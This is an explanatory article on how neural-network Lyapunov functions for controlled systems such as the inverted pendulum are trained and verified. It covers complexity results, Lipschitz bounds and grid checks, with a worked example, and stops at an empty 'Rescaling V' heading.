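# Verifying neural Lyapunov functions with Lipschitz bounds and state-space grids

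## What is a neural Lyapunov function, and what has to be checked?

A Lyapunov function shows that a moving system will settle at its intended resting state. It assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the resting state, positive at every other state, and falls as the system moves. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892, and engineers have used it since to show that controlled machines return to their intended state after a disturbance. A neural Lyapunov function is a neural network trained to have the same properties. Training does not guarantee these properties, so they must be verified afterwards.

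### The inverted pendulum

A common test system is the inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor at its lower end must hold upright. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, model it with the equation

mℓ²θ̈ = mgℓ sin θ − βθ̇ + u

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ and θ̈ are its first and second rates of change, m and ℓ are the mass and length of the pendulum, g is gravity, β is friction and u is the motor's torque. The angle and the angular velocity together make up the state, x = (θ, θ̇), because for a given torque nothing else affects where the pendulum goes next. A controller is a rule that picks the torque from the state. Richards and colleagues use a weighted sum of angle and velocity, with weights from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a textbook method that is optimal for a linear approximation of the system. In much later work the controller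 is itself a neural network.

Putting the controller into the equation gives the closed-loop system f, which depends only on the state. In discrete time, f(x) is the next state, a hundredth of a second later in this example. In continuous time, f(x) is the rate at which the state changes. The resting state, or equilibrium, is a state that the system does not leave. By convention it is the origin, x = 0, which here means the upright pole at zero velocity.

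The motor's torque is limited, so once the pole leans past a certain angle, gravity overcomes the motor and the pole falls. Only some starting states lead back to upright. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the system returns to rest without leaving the set. The largest such set is the true region of attraction, and the practical aim is to prove that as much of it as possible is safe. Richards and colleagues have learning robots in mind. A robot that experiments with its own movements can always recover if it stays inside a region of attraction.

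### Lyapunov's theorem

Take a function V of the state and a region D around the origin. Suppose that V(0) = 0 and that V(x) > 0 at every other state in D. Lyapunov's theorem adds one more requirement, the decrease condition. In discrete time it reads

V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in D except 0

and in continuous time

∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x in D except 0.

The gradient ∇V(x) points in the direction V rises fastest, and f(x) is the velocity of the state. By the chain rule, their dot product is the rate at which V changes along the system's path, written V̇. If the conditions hold, the resting state is asymptotically stable, which means that the system converges to it from every state close enough. The margin at a given state is the rate at which V falls there.

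The theorem is useful because its decrease condition concerns a single step or a single instant, so checking it doesn't require solving the equations of motion or following a path to its end. But the condition must hold at all of the infinitely many states in D.

Sometimes algebra can check every state at once. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³, which can rest at −1, 0 or 1. For V(x) = x², the gradient is 2x, so V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1. There is no such one-line calculation for a trained network with thousands of weights.

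### Why a level set of V is a region of attraction

A state in D may not return to rest even if V decreases at that state, because its successor may lie outside D, where the decrease condition may fail.

A level set, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c, avoids the problem. Suppose a bounded level set lies inside D. From any state x in it other than the origin, V(f(x)) < V(x) ≤ c, so the next state is also in the level set. The same argument applies to every later state, so the system never leaves the level set, and V can stop falling only at the origin. We can enlarge the region by raising c until the level set touches a state where the decrease condition fails.

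A neural V raises another problem in discrete time, because a verifier checks only a bounded box of states and V may be low again outside it. A state near the edge could then leave the box in one step even though V decreases. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) solves this with a second, larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first. The method computes the smallest value c\* that V takes in the ring between the two boxes and uses only level sets with c below c\*. Since V starts below c\* and decreases at each step, the next state cannot be in the ring, where V is at least c\*, so it stays in the inner box. In continuous time the state cannot jump, so it is enough that the level set does not touch the edge of the box.

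### Why use a network at all?

Converse theorems guarantee that stable systems have Lyapunov functions, but they typically don't show how to construct one (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*).

The oldest choice is a quadratic function, V(x) = xᵀPx with a positive definite matrix P. For a linear system ẋ = Ax, solving the matrix equation PA + AᵀP = −Q, for any positive definite Q, gives a suitable P. Liu and colleagues used a quadratic function to verify, within a millisecond, that a pendulum with no limit on its motor's torque returns to upright from every state. With a torque limit, however, the true region of attraction has an irregular outline. The level sets of a quadratic function are always ellipsoids, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region may miss much of it.

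Sum-of-squares methods allow more shapes. They set V(x) = m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a list of monomials such as x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₁x₂, and Q is an unknown positive semidefinite matrix. A semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, then searches for a Q under which positivity and decrease both hold. Because the search imposes these conditions as constraints, any solution is already proven to satisfy them. However, the dynamics must be polynomial, and the user must fix the monomials in advance. The pendulum's dynamics are not polynomial. A Taylor polynomial can stand in for the sine, but the torque limit puts a kink in the dynamics that the method cannot represent. Richards and colleagues certified more of the true region with a network than with either alternative in their pendulum experiment.

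Liu and colleagues compared verified networks with sixth-degree sum-of-squares functions on other systems, measuring the share of the true region that each could certify. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, the network covered 95.64% and the sum-of-squares function 94.17% in a mild setting. In a stiffer setting, the figures were 85.12% and 70.88% respectively. On a model of two connected power generators, whose equations contain a sine, the network covered 82.52% and the sum-of-squares function 18.53%. The network's advantage evidently depends on the system. On a ten-dimensional example in the same paper, a quadratic function gave the best possible ellipsoid, and the network, which Liu and colleagues had kept small so that they could verify it, certified less than the quadratic function did.

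### Training, and the loop between learner and verifier

Unlike the semidefinite program, training does not impose the conditions. It penalises violations at sampled states. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, write the usual loss for N samples x₁, …, x_N as the average of

max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ)) + V(0)².

Each term is zero where its condition holds, apart from exact ties, and grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of V, and often those of a neural controller, until the loss is small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that training both from random weights often fails because a random controller may make the system unstable. They first train the controller to copy an LQR controller, then train V for it, and finally train the two together.

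The result is a candidate network that nobody has yet verified. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) pairs the learner with a second program, called a falsifier, which searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If the falsifier finds one, this counterexample is added to the training set and the network is retrained. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no violation remains, so it also serves as the verifier.

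In this loop, a learner given one or two counterexamples at a time may overfit them, as *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports. It repairs V at those states, and the next counterexample turns up close by. The paper therefore adds further points along with each counterexample. Exhaustive search is also slow, so *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) replaces the solver during training with projected gradient descent, which moves sampled states in the direction that makes the violation worse. This finds counterexamples quickly but can miss some, so only a verifier can end the loop with a proof.

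### What a million clean samples leave open

An example from Zhong and colleagues shows that a perfect score on samples does not guarantee stability. Take the one-dimensional system ẋ = u − x(x − P)(x − Q) and the candidate V(x) = x² + sin²(πx). V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, but it does not increase steadily away from the origin. Its slope is zero at two positive values of x, and P and Q are set to those values, roughly 0.56 and 0.90.

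Suppose the controller outputs u = 0, and consider only positive states. Between 0 and P, and again above Q, the slope of V is positive and x decreases. Between P and Q, the slope is negative and x increases. V therefore falls in all three regions, and the decrease condition holds at every positive state except P and Q. A million states drawn at random from this range will almost certainly include neither, and even if they did, the loss would still be zero because V̇ is exactly zero at both. Yet every state above P moves to Q and stays there, so most starting states between 0 and 2, for example, never return to rest even though the candidate has zero loss.

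Designers can make this failure detectable by requiring the function to decrease by some margin. Wei and colleagues, for instance, add small positive constants to their loss terms because they train on finitely many states. With such a constant, the loss is positive in a narrow strip around P and another around Q, and a large sample will hit both. But a violation can be narrower than any given sample spacing. A regular grid of a million points has 1,000 values on each axis of the pendulum's two-dimensional state, or about one every 0.36 degrees if the angle covers a full turn. In six dimensions it has 10 values on each axis, and in twenty dimensions 2.

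A statistical guarantee from the test is of limited use because it bounds only the volume of the violations, and volume is a poor measure of harm. If violations fill a fraction p of the region, a million fresh random samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is about 5% when p is three in a million. A test that finds no violations therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that violations fill less than about three millionths of the region. In the example above, the violating states have zero volume, yet one of them traps every state above P.

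The gap also appears in practice. Liu and colleagues trained on 300,000 sampled states with a loss based on Zubov's equation. The equation's exact solution is a Lyapunov function that takes values between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 at the boundary of the true region. With a perfect network, they could have verified level sets with c close to 1. They verified c = 0.898 and c = 0.640 for the two oscillators and c = 0.742 for the power system. They attribute the shortfall to approximation error and to the need for a network large enough to fit the solution but small enough to verify.

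### Building positivity into the network

The network's architecture can guarantee half of what has to be checked, that V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Richards and colleagues set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of the output of a network φ. A squared length is never negative, so V(x) is positive wherever φ(x) is not zero. They make each layer output zero if and only if its input is zero, so φ(x) is zero only at the origin.

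Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function to each entry. The network has no added constants, so it maps zero to zero. The activation is a function such as tanh or the leaky ReLU, which is zero only at zero. An ordinary ReLU would not work because it turns every negative number into zero. W stacks two blocks, GᵀG + εI on top and an unrestricted block H below, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. If z is not zero, then zᵀ(GᵀG + εI)z = |Gz|² + ε|z|² is positive, so Wz cannot be zero. The same argument at each layer shows that φ(x) = 0 only at x = 0. It holds for every G and H, so training can change them freely without breaking positivity. The only restriction is that no layer may be narrower than the one before it.

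Ledesma Martin and Pauli try several other constructions that make V positive away from the origin, including V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁, where g is an ordinary network and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state's entries. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive away from the origin. For a plain network without such a term, they must verify positivity separately in every part of the region.

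No construction of this kind guarantees the decrease condition, because that condition depends on the system as well as V. For example, the failed candidate x² + sin²(πx) is the squared length of the vector (x, sin πx), which is zero only at x = 0. Zhong and colleagues also require φ to be smoothly invertible, which gives V a single valley and rules out false resting places like Q. Even then, V may increase along the system's path, so the decrease condition must still be checked. This is hardest near the origin, where V(x) and V(f(x)) both approach zero and so does the margin between them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin from their check, and acknowledge that this leaves convergence to the origin itself unproven.

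### Terms for the check

Samples fail as proof because nothing in them limits how fast a function can change from one sample to the next. The quantity that does limit it is the Lipschitz constant. For a function g it is the smallest number L such that

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all states x and y.

The function sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, and samples at the wrong spacing would make it look flat. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and it may be much larger than the constant. In discrete time, the decrease condition concerns the function V(f(x)) − V(x), and a Lipschitz bound on this function allows a check on a finite grid to cover the states between grid points.

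A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false candidate. Even a program that rejects everything is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it accepts every valid candidate and rejects every invalid one. Many practical checks are sound but conservative, meaning they also reject some valid candidates. A typical one computes an upper bound on V(f(x)) − V(x) over a small box of states. If the bound is negative, V decreases from every state in the box. Otherwise, either V fails to decrease somewhere in the box or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone isn't enough to tell which.

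## Why can the conditions not be checked exactly?

The decrease condition requires a quantity g(x) to be negative, where g(x) is V(f(x)) − V(x) in discrete time and ∇V(x) · f(x) in continuous time. An exact check would find the largest value of g in the region away from the origin and determine whether it is negative. Whether an algorithm can do this depends on the functions that make up V and f. For ReLU networks, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For deep networks with tanh activations, no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish with the right answer.

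### Local search can miss a violation

The infinite number of states is only part of the difficulty. For a linear system with a quadratic V, a single matrix calculation checks that V decreases at all of the infinitely many states. A search would also work if g had only one peak, because it could reach that peak by following the slope uphill from any state.

With a neural V, g usually has many peaks, and a gradient search can stop at one where g is negative and miss a violation elsewhere. This can happen even in the earlier one-dimensional example, g(x) = −2x²(1 − x²). If the region runs from x = 0.1 to x = 1.1, just past the point x = 1 where g turns positive, g is lowest near x = 0.71 and rises on both sides. A search that starts at 0.5 climbs to the left edge, finds g ≈ −0.02 there and reports no violation. A search that starts at 0.8 climbs to the right edge, where g ≈ 0.51. Two starting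 points are enough in this example, but nobody knows in advance how many a network in six dimensions needs. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) therefore follows every unsuccessful gradient search with a sound verifier.

### ReLU networks: 2ⁿ patterns

When its input is positive, a ReLU neuron is on and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A state produces that pattern exactly when it satisfies one linear inequality per neuron. Maximising a weighted sum under linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers solve in polynomial time. Solving one linear program for each pattern and taking the largest result gives the exact maximum of g.

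The exponential comes from the 2ⁿ possible activation patterns of n neurons. This count includes every neuron in g, which in discrete time contains the controller and two copies of V, one evaluated at x and the other at f(x). If V has 16 neurons and the controller has 8, g has 40 neurons and 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about a trillion. g is a ReLU network only if the dynamics are also piecewise linear.

A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this growth in every case, because it is NP-complete to decide whether a network maps any input in a given set to an output in another given set. An example is deciding whether there is a state at which g is not negative. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete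 problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced an early solver for ReLU networks, claimed that the problem is NP-complete, but both halves of the proof had flaws. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), an expanded version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), repaired them. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per neuron, and check it with a linear program.

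To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, both papers translate 3SAT into it. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A network's inputs are real numbers, so the translation must force each one to be 0 or 1. The part of the original network that was supposed to do this also accepted ½. Sälzer and Lange's replacement needs only one hidden layer:

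- Each input xᵢ, between 0 and 1, adds |xᵢ − ½| to the output. Two ReLUs can compute this, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.
- Each clause subtracts a penalty. For "A or B or C" the penalty is ReLU(1 − x_A − x_B − x_C), which is 0 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − x.

The output therefore reaches n/2 if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

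The same construction shows that the decrease condition is hard to check. Let N(x) be this output minus n/2, with the origin moved to the centre of the box of inputs, and let V(x) = ‖x‖₁. Let f map x to the state whose first entry is ReLU(N(x) + ‖x‖₁) and whose other entries are zero. Both V and f are ReLU networks, and V(f(x)) − V(x) equals the larger of N(x) and −‖x‖₁. V decreases at every state except the origin if and only if N is negative throughout the box, which means no choice of true and false satisfies the clauses.

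An invalid candidate always has a short certificate of its invalidity, namely the pattern that contains a violation, but a valid candidate may have no short certificate of its validity. If every valid candidate had one, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and most computer scientists doubt that the two classes are equal.

### Fewer dimensions, fewer patterns

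2ⁿ is often far too high an estimate, because most patterns never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the pendulum's two-dimensional state space. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so a hundred neurons can produce at most 5,051 patterns, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. In twelve dimensions, the limit for a hundred neurons is about 10¹⁵.

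According to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(kd) linear pieces. For a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs, this is polynomial in n, so enumerating the pieces takes polynomial time. But the exponent grows quickly, because the controller, the dynamics and V feed into one another in the decrease condition and their layers add up. If each is a network with one hidden layer, then k = 3, and for the pendulum, where d = 2, the bound is on the order of n⁶.

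Froese and colleagues also prove that this enumeration is close to the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time. Under this hypothesis, any general algorithm for networks of fixed depth needs time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to d. If the number of inputs is fixed and the depth may grow, the problem is again NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case and do not show that any given trained network is hard to verify. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm is slow on some networks, but those could be very unlike the ones that training produces. The hard networks in Sälzer and Lange's proof encode logic puzzles and have one input for each logical variable, whereas the pendulum's network has only two inputs. Simple restrictions on the network don't exclude hard cases, though. Sälzer and Lange show that they exist even among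 networks with a single hidden layer, and among networks whose weights are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. Only experiments can show how hard trained Lyapunov functions are to verify.

### Tanh, exponentials and sines

Smooth functions have no finite list of linear pieces, so the method of patterns does not apply to them. For them, the question is whether the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer.

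The decrease condition can be checked exactly if V and f are both polynomials. It is then a statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and inequalities, and Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any such statement. But Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that the general method, which eliminates the variables one after another, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

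If formulas can use the sine as well as addition and multiplication, and their variables can range over all real numbers, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some values satisfy it. The sine is zero at evenly spaced points along the whole real line, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers. Formulas can then express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution.

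This argument fails for the pendulum, however, because a verifier works on a bounded box of states, where the sine has only finitely many zeros. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues describe the bounded case as undecidable too, but their proof covers only formulas that may contain arbitrary computable functions. It relies on specially built numbers, each of which is zero exactly when a certain computer program never halts. Such numbers do not occur in a pendulum's equations. Gao and colleagues list decidability as an open question for formulas built from addition, multiplication and the sine on a bounded box.

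Networks with tanh lead to a different open problem. The function tanh is a ratio of exponentials, so a formula can replace y = tanh(t) with

(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ) · y = eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ.

Every question about a tanh network thus becomes a question about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all such questions, and the problem has been open since the 1950s. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on systems with neural network controllers, notes that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. It also proves, under mild assumptions and without the conjecture, that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

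Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a converse. An algorithm that could verify every network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations would also solve Tarski's problem. NLReLU is the less common function ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and the proof needs it to build a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

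where σ is the sigmoid. With logarithms, a formula can express multiplication as addition, and from there the restricted form of the exponential that the proof requires. The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore holds for networks that may use all these activations. For tanh alone, only one direction is proven: a solution to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

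### A tolerance makes the question decidable

Gao and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the verifier may be wrong by a small amount δ in one direction. Their theorem covers all statements with bounded variables and computable functions, including exp, sin and tanh. Applied to the decrease condition, it gives an algorithm that returns one of two answers for any δ > 0:

- g is negative throughout the region, or
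- g is at least −δ at some state.

The first answer proves that the condition holds. The second may be a false alarm, because V may still decrease at that state, but by less than δ.

The algorithm approximates M, the maximum of g over the region, with an error of less than δ/4. If the approximation is below −δ/2, then M is below −δ/4, and the first answer is correct. Otherwise, M is above −3δ/4, and the second answer is correct. The tolerance removes the need to determine whether M is exactly zero, which an algorithm may be unable to do even though it can compute M to any precision.

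Repeating the check with smaller and smaller δ eventually accepts every candidate for which M is negative. If M is positive, a close enough approximation will show that too. Only candidates for which M is exactly zero stay unresolved. One is x² + sin²(πx), the failed candidate with zero training loss, whose rate of change is zero at P and Q. On a region that contains P and Q, the check gives the second answer for every δ, so it neither wrongly accepts the candidate nor refutes it.

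The theorem also shows that, with exponentials and sines on a bounded domain, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete once the question includes the tolerance. By this measure, it is no harder than the exact question for ReLU networks. Gao and colleagues designed dReal, a solver that several neural Lyapunov methods use, to answer the version with the tolerance.

With a tolerance of δ, every valid Lyapunov function fails the check near the origin, because g is zero at the origin and therefore above −δ at every state close enough to it. For V(x) = x² and ẋ = −x + x³, with δ = 0.01, this happens whenever |x| is below about 0.07. Verifiers therefore leave out a small box around the origin, and Wu and colleagues work out what the remaining check proves. Suppose V is positive outside a box of half-width ε and decreases there by more than ζ at each step. A system that starts at x₀ in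 a verified level set must then enter the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, because otherwise V would become negative outside the box. The system may leave again, but it stays in a small level set around the box and keeps returning to the box if V, the controller and the dynamics have finite Lipschitz constants, the controller's output at the origin is close to what the equilibrium needs, and ε is small enough. A designer can make this level set as small as desired by reducing ε.

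### The exact Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute

Approximating M takes only finitely many evaluations of g. On a bounded region, every computable function has a computable rule for how close two inputs must be for their outputs to agree to a given precision. A Lipschitz bound L on g gives a simple rule of this kind, since the values of g at two states within δ/(4L) of each other differ by at most δ/4.

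The smallest valid L would allow the widest grid spacing, but finding it is hard, again because of the neurons' on/off patterns. Take a network with one hidden layer, h(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ). Within one linear piece, its gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are on. In Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum over all patterns that occur. Since the vectors can partly cancel, there is no simple rule for choosing which neurons to include. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer.

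Approximating the Lipschitz constant can also be hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate it within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. This result applies when distance is measured by the sum of the coordinate differences or by the largest one. Froese and colleagues report that, for networks with two hidden layers, guaranteeing an approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard.

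Convexity does not make the problem easier for the Euclidean distance, even though the earlier proofs relied on cancellation between positive and negative output weights aᵢ, and a convex network's are all positive. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (August 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the number of inputs must still appear in the exponent of the running time. *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (August 2026) extends this to a family of other distances and shows that enumerating the linear pieces is again close to optimal.

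Convex networks are an exception when distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. Froese and colleagues show how to compute their Lipschitz constant in polynomial time in this case. With one hidden layer, this is possible because only the largest entry of the gradient matters, and moving far enough along one axis switches on exactly the neurons that increase the entry for that axis. However, the grid method needs a bound for g, which may not be convex even if V is.

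Sampling does not solve the problem, because the steepest slope among the sampled states is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a verifier that uses too small a value can accept a false candidate. Even the sampled slopes may be wrong at the kinks of a ReLU network, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, software computes a slope of 0 if it takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, or 2 if it takes that slope to be 1.

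The slope-based route must therefore use upper bounds. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) give the same reason for the loose bounds used by verifiers for a related kind of certificate. The check stays sound however loose the upper bound is, but a looser bound requires a finer grid.

### Exact methods and floating-point arithmetic

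Exact checks exist for some neural Lyapunov functions. If V, the controller and the dynamics are all piecewise linear, a mixed-integer solver can decide whether the decrease condition holds, using one on/off variable per ReLU, and it can handle small networks. Jordan and Dimakis compute exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks in a similar way. But few machines have piecewise-linear dynamics. Wu and colleagues note that some earlier work assumed the dynamics were themselves a ReLU network, so the proof applies to that network and not to the machine it approximates. Wu and colleagues instead enclose the true dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds, which keeps the check sound for the real equations but makes it conservative.

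Even an exact method can give a wrong answer if its arithmetic is rounded. The proofs above assume exact numbers, but most solvers use floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits in the 64-bit format and 7 in the 32-bit format. *Reluplex* lists floating-point arithmetic among the implementation details crucial to the solver's speed. Rounding matters most where the margin is small. In the 32-bit format, the closest numbers to 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ below it and 12 × 10⁻⁸ above it. If V(x) is 1 and V(f(x)) is 1 + 10⁻⁸, the computer stores both as 1 and the increase is lost. Rounding errors from earlier layers can then give the computed difference the wrong sign. Solvers also commonly treat a constraint as satisfied if it fails by less than about a millionth, which can matter as much as the rounding.

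The controller on the machine also rounds, so a proof about the ideal network does not quite apply to the program that runs. Modelling the program's arithmetic bit by bit would close this gap, but it makes the problem harder. Isac and colleagues report that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with fixed-precision numbers and specifications about their individual bits, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP.

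Exact fractions avoid rounding in the solver but slow it down. A verifier can also round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that errors only make the check more conservative. Or it can require V to decrease by a minimum amount, such as Wu and colleagues' ζ, and ignore rounding errors smaller than that. This last method is sound only with a proven bound on the rounding errors.

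## How does a Lipschitz bound turn a finite grid into a proof?

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the decrease in the Lyapunov function V can shrink between a grid point and the states around it. If V falls far enough at the grid point, it must also fall at every state nearby. If these neighbourhoods cover the region, checking the finitely many grid points proves that V decreases throughout it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) used this check for systems that learn while staying inside a region of attraction, and Richards and colleagues adopted it for a neural Lyapunov function.

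### The check at a grid point

The change in V over one step is D(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x). From here on, D denotes this function, not a region. Square cells of half-width τ cover the region, with a grid point at the centre of each. In the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest coordinate difference, every state x in the region lies within τ of some grid point y.

Let L be a Lipschitz bound on D. Then

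D(x) ≤ D(y) + L|x − y| ≤ D(y) + Lτ.

If D(y) < −Lτ, the right-hand side is negative, so V decreases at every state in the cell around y. If this holds at every grid point, V decreases throughout the region.

A grid point y can fail the check for two reasons. If D(y) ≥ 0, then y is a counterexample to the candidate V. If D(y) lies between −Lτ and 0, V decreases at y, but not by enough to guarantee a decrease throughout the cell. Checking smaller cells may then settle whether it does. Badings and colleagues apply a version of this check to systems with random disturbances, where V must decrease on average. Their verifier refines only the cells where refinement could help.

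The cells that pass are useful even if others fail, because the aim is to find a level set on which V decreases. Richards and colleagues go through the grid points in order of increasing V to find how far the condition holds. If L_V is a Lipschitz bound on V, then V varies within each cell by at most L_Vτ from its value at the centre. To avoid every failed cell entirely, the level set must have a level c below V(y) − L_Vτ for every grid point y that fails.

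Other distances work, as long as every constant uses the same one. In Euclidean distance, the corner of a two-dimensional cell is √2·τ from the centre, so the threshold becomes −√2·Lτ. Wei and colleagues use this Euclidean form as the simplest of three bounds in their verifier. Badings and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. In d dimensions that sum can reach d times the half-width, so they make the cells narrower by a factor of d.

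### Building L from its parts

A verifier can assemble L from separate bounds on V and f. For any two states x and y,

|D(x) − D(y)| ≤ |V(f(x)) − V(f(y))| + |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L_V L_f |x − y| + L_V |x − y|,

so L = L_V(L_f + 1) is a valid bound. The first term multiplies two constants because V acts on the output of f. L_V must hold at the successor states f(x) as well as in the region itself.

L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop dynamics, so it depends on the controller. If the dynamics are F(x, u), where u is the control input, and the controller is π, then f(x) = F(x, π(x)). A change in the state affects F both directly and through the controller, so L_f = L_F(1 + L_π) when distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences. A controller that reacts sharply to small changes in the state therefore raises L, even if it brings the system to rest sooner.

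This rule doesn't account for the direction in which the controller pushes. For example, if F(x, u) = x + u and the controller is u = −0.1x, the closed-loop system is f(x) = 0.9x. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.9, but the rule gives 1 × (1 + 0.1) = 1.1 because it allows for a controller that enlarges the state instead of reducing it.

Badings and colleagues avoid one of the two terms in L. They compute a lower bound on V over the whole cell by passing intervals through the network layer by layer, and use it in place of the Lipschitz lower bound V(y) − L_Vτ. They then need a Lipschitz bound only for V(f(x)). They say that the interval bound is usually tighter than the Lipschitz one.

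For a network, the same multiplication applies to the layers. Each layer contributes a bound on how much its weight matrix can stretch a vector, times the steepest slope of its activation function. The product can be far larger than the true constant. The V of Richards and colleagues needs one more step because it is a squared length, |φ(x)|², and a square has no single Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain. Factoring the difference gives

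|φ(x)|² − |φ(y)|² = (φ(x) − φ(y)) · (φ(x) + φ(y)),

so L_V = 2BL_φ, where B is the greatest length of φ in the region. On the level set V ≤ 1, B is at most 1. On smaller level sets, B is smaller and so is L_V. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* likewise uses local Lipschitz constants for its V instead of one global constant. The paper reports that this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantees.

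### A worked example

Take the system f(x) = 0.9x on the square [−1, 1]², with the candidate V(x) = max(|x₁|, |x₂|). A ReLU network with six neurons represents this V exactly. Four neurons in the first layer compute the absolute values, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Two in the second layer complete the maximum, since

max(|x₁|, |x₂|) = ReLU(|x₂|) + ReLU(|x₁| − |x₂|).

Each step shrinks both coordinates by a tenth, so V(f(x)) = 0.9V(x) and D(x) = −0.1V(x). This proves the candidate is valid without a grid, so the example shows only how much computation the grid check needs.

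In the maximum norm, V changes by at most the distance between two states, so L_V = 1. With L_f = 0.9, the bound is L = 1 × (0.9 + 1) = 1.9. (The true Lipschitz constant of D is 0.1, 19 times smaller.)

Suppose the goal is to certify every state with V at least 0.1. The hardest cells are those at the inner edge, where the margin is smallest. The centre of such a cell may lie up to τ further in, so the margin there may be as small as 0.1(0.1 − τ). The check requires

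0.1(0.1 − τ) > 1.9τ,

which simplifies to 0.01 > 2τ, or τ < 0.005. Each cell is 2τ wide and each side of the square has length 2, so the grid needs about 200 points per axis, or 40,000 in all. With Euclidean distance, the same calculation gives τ < 0.0036 and about 78,000 points.

### Rescaling V

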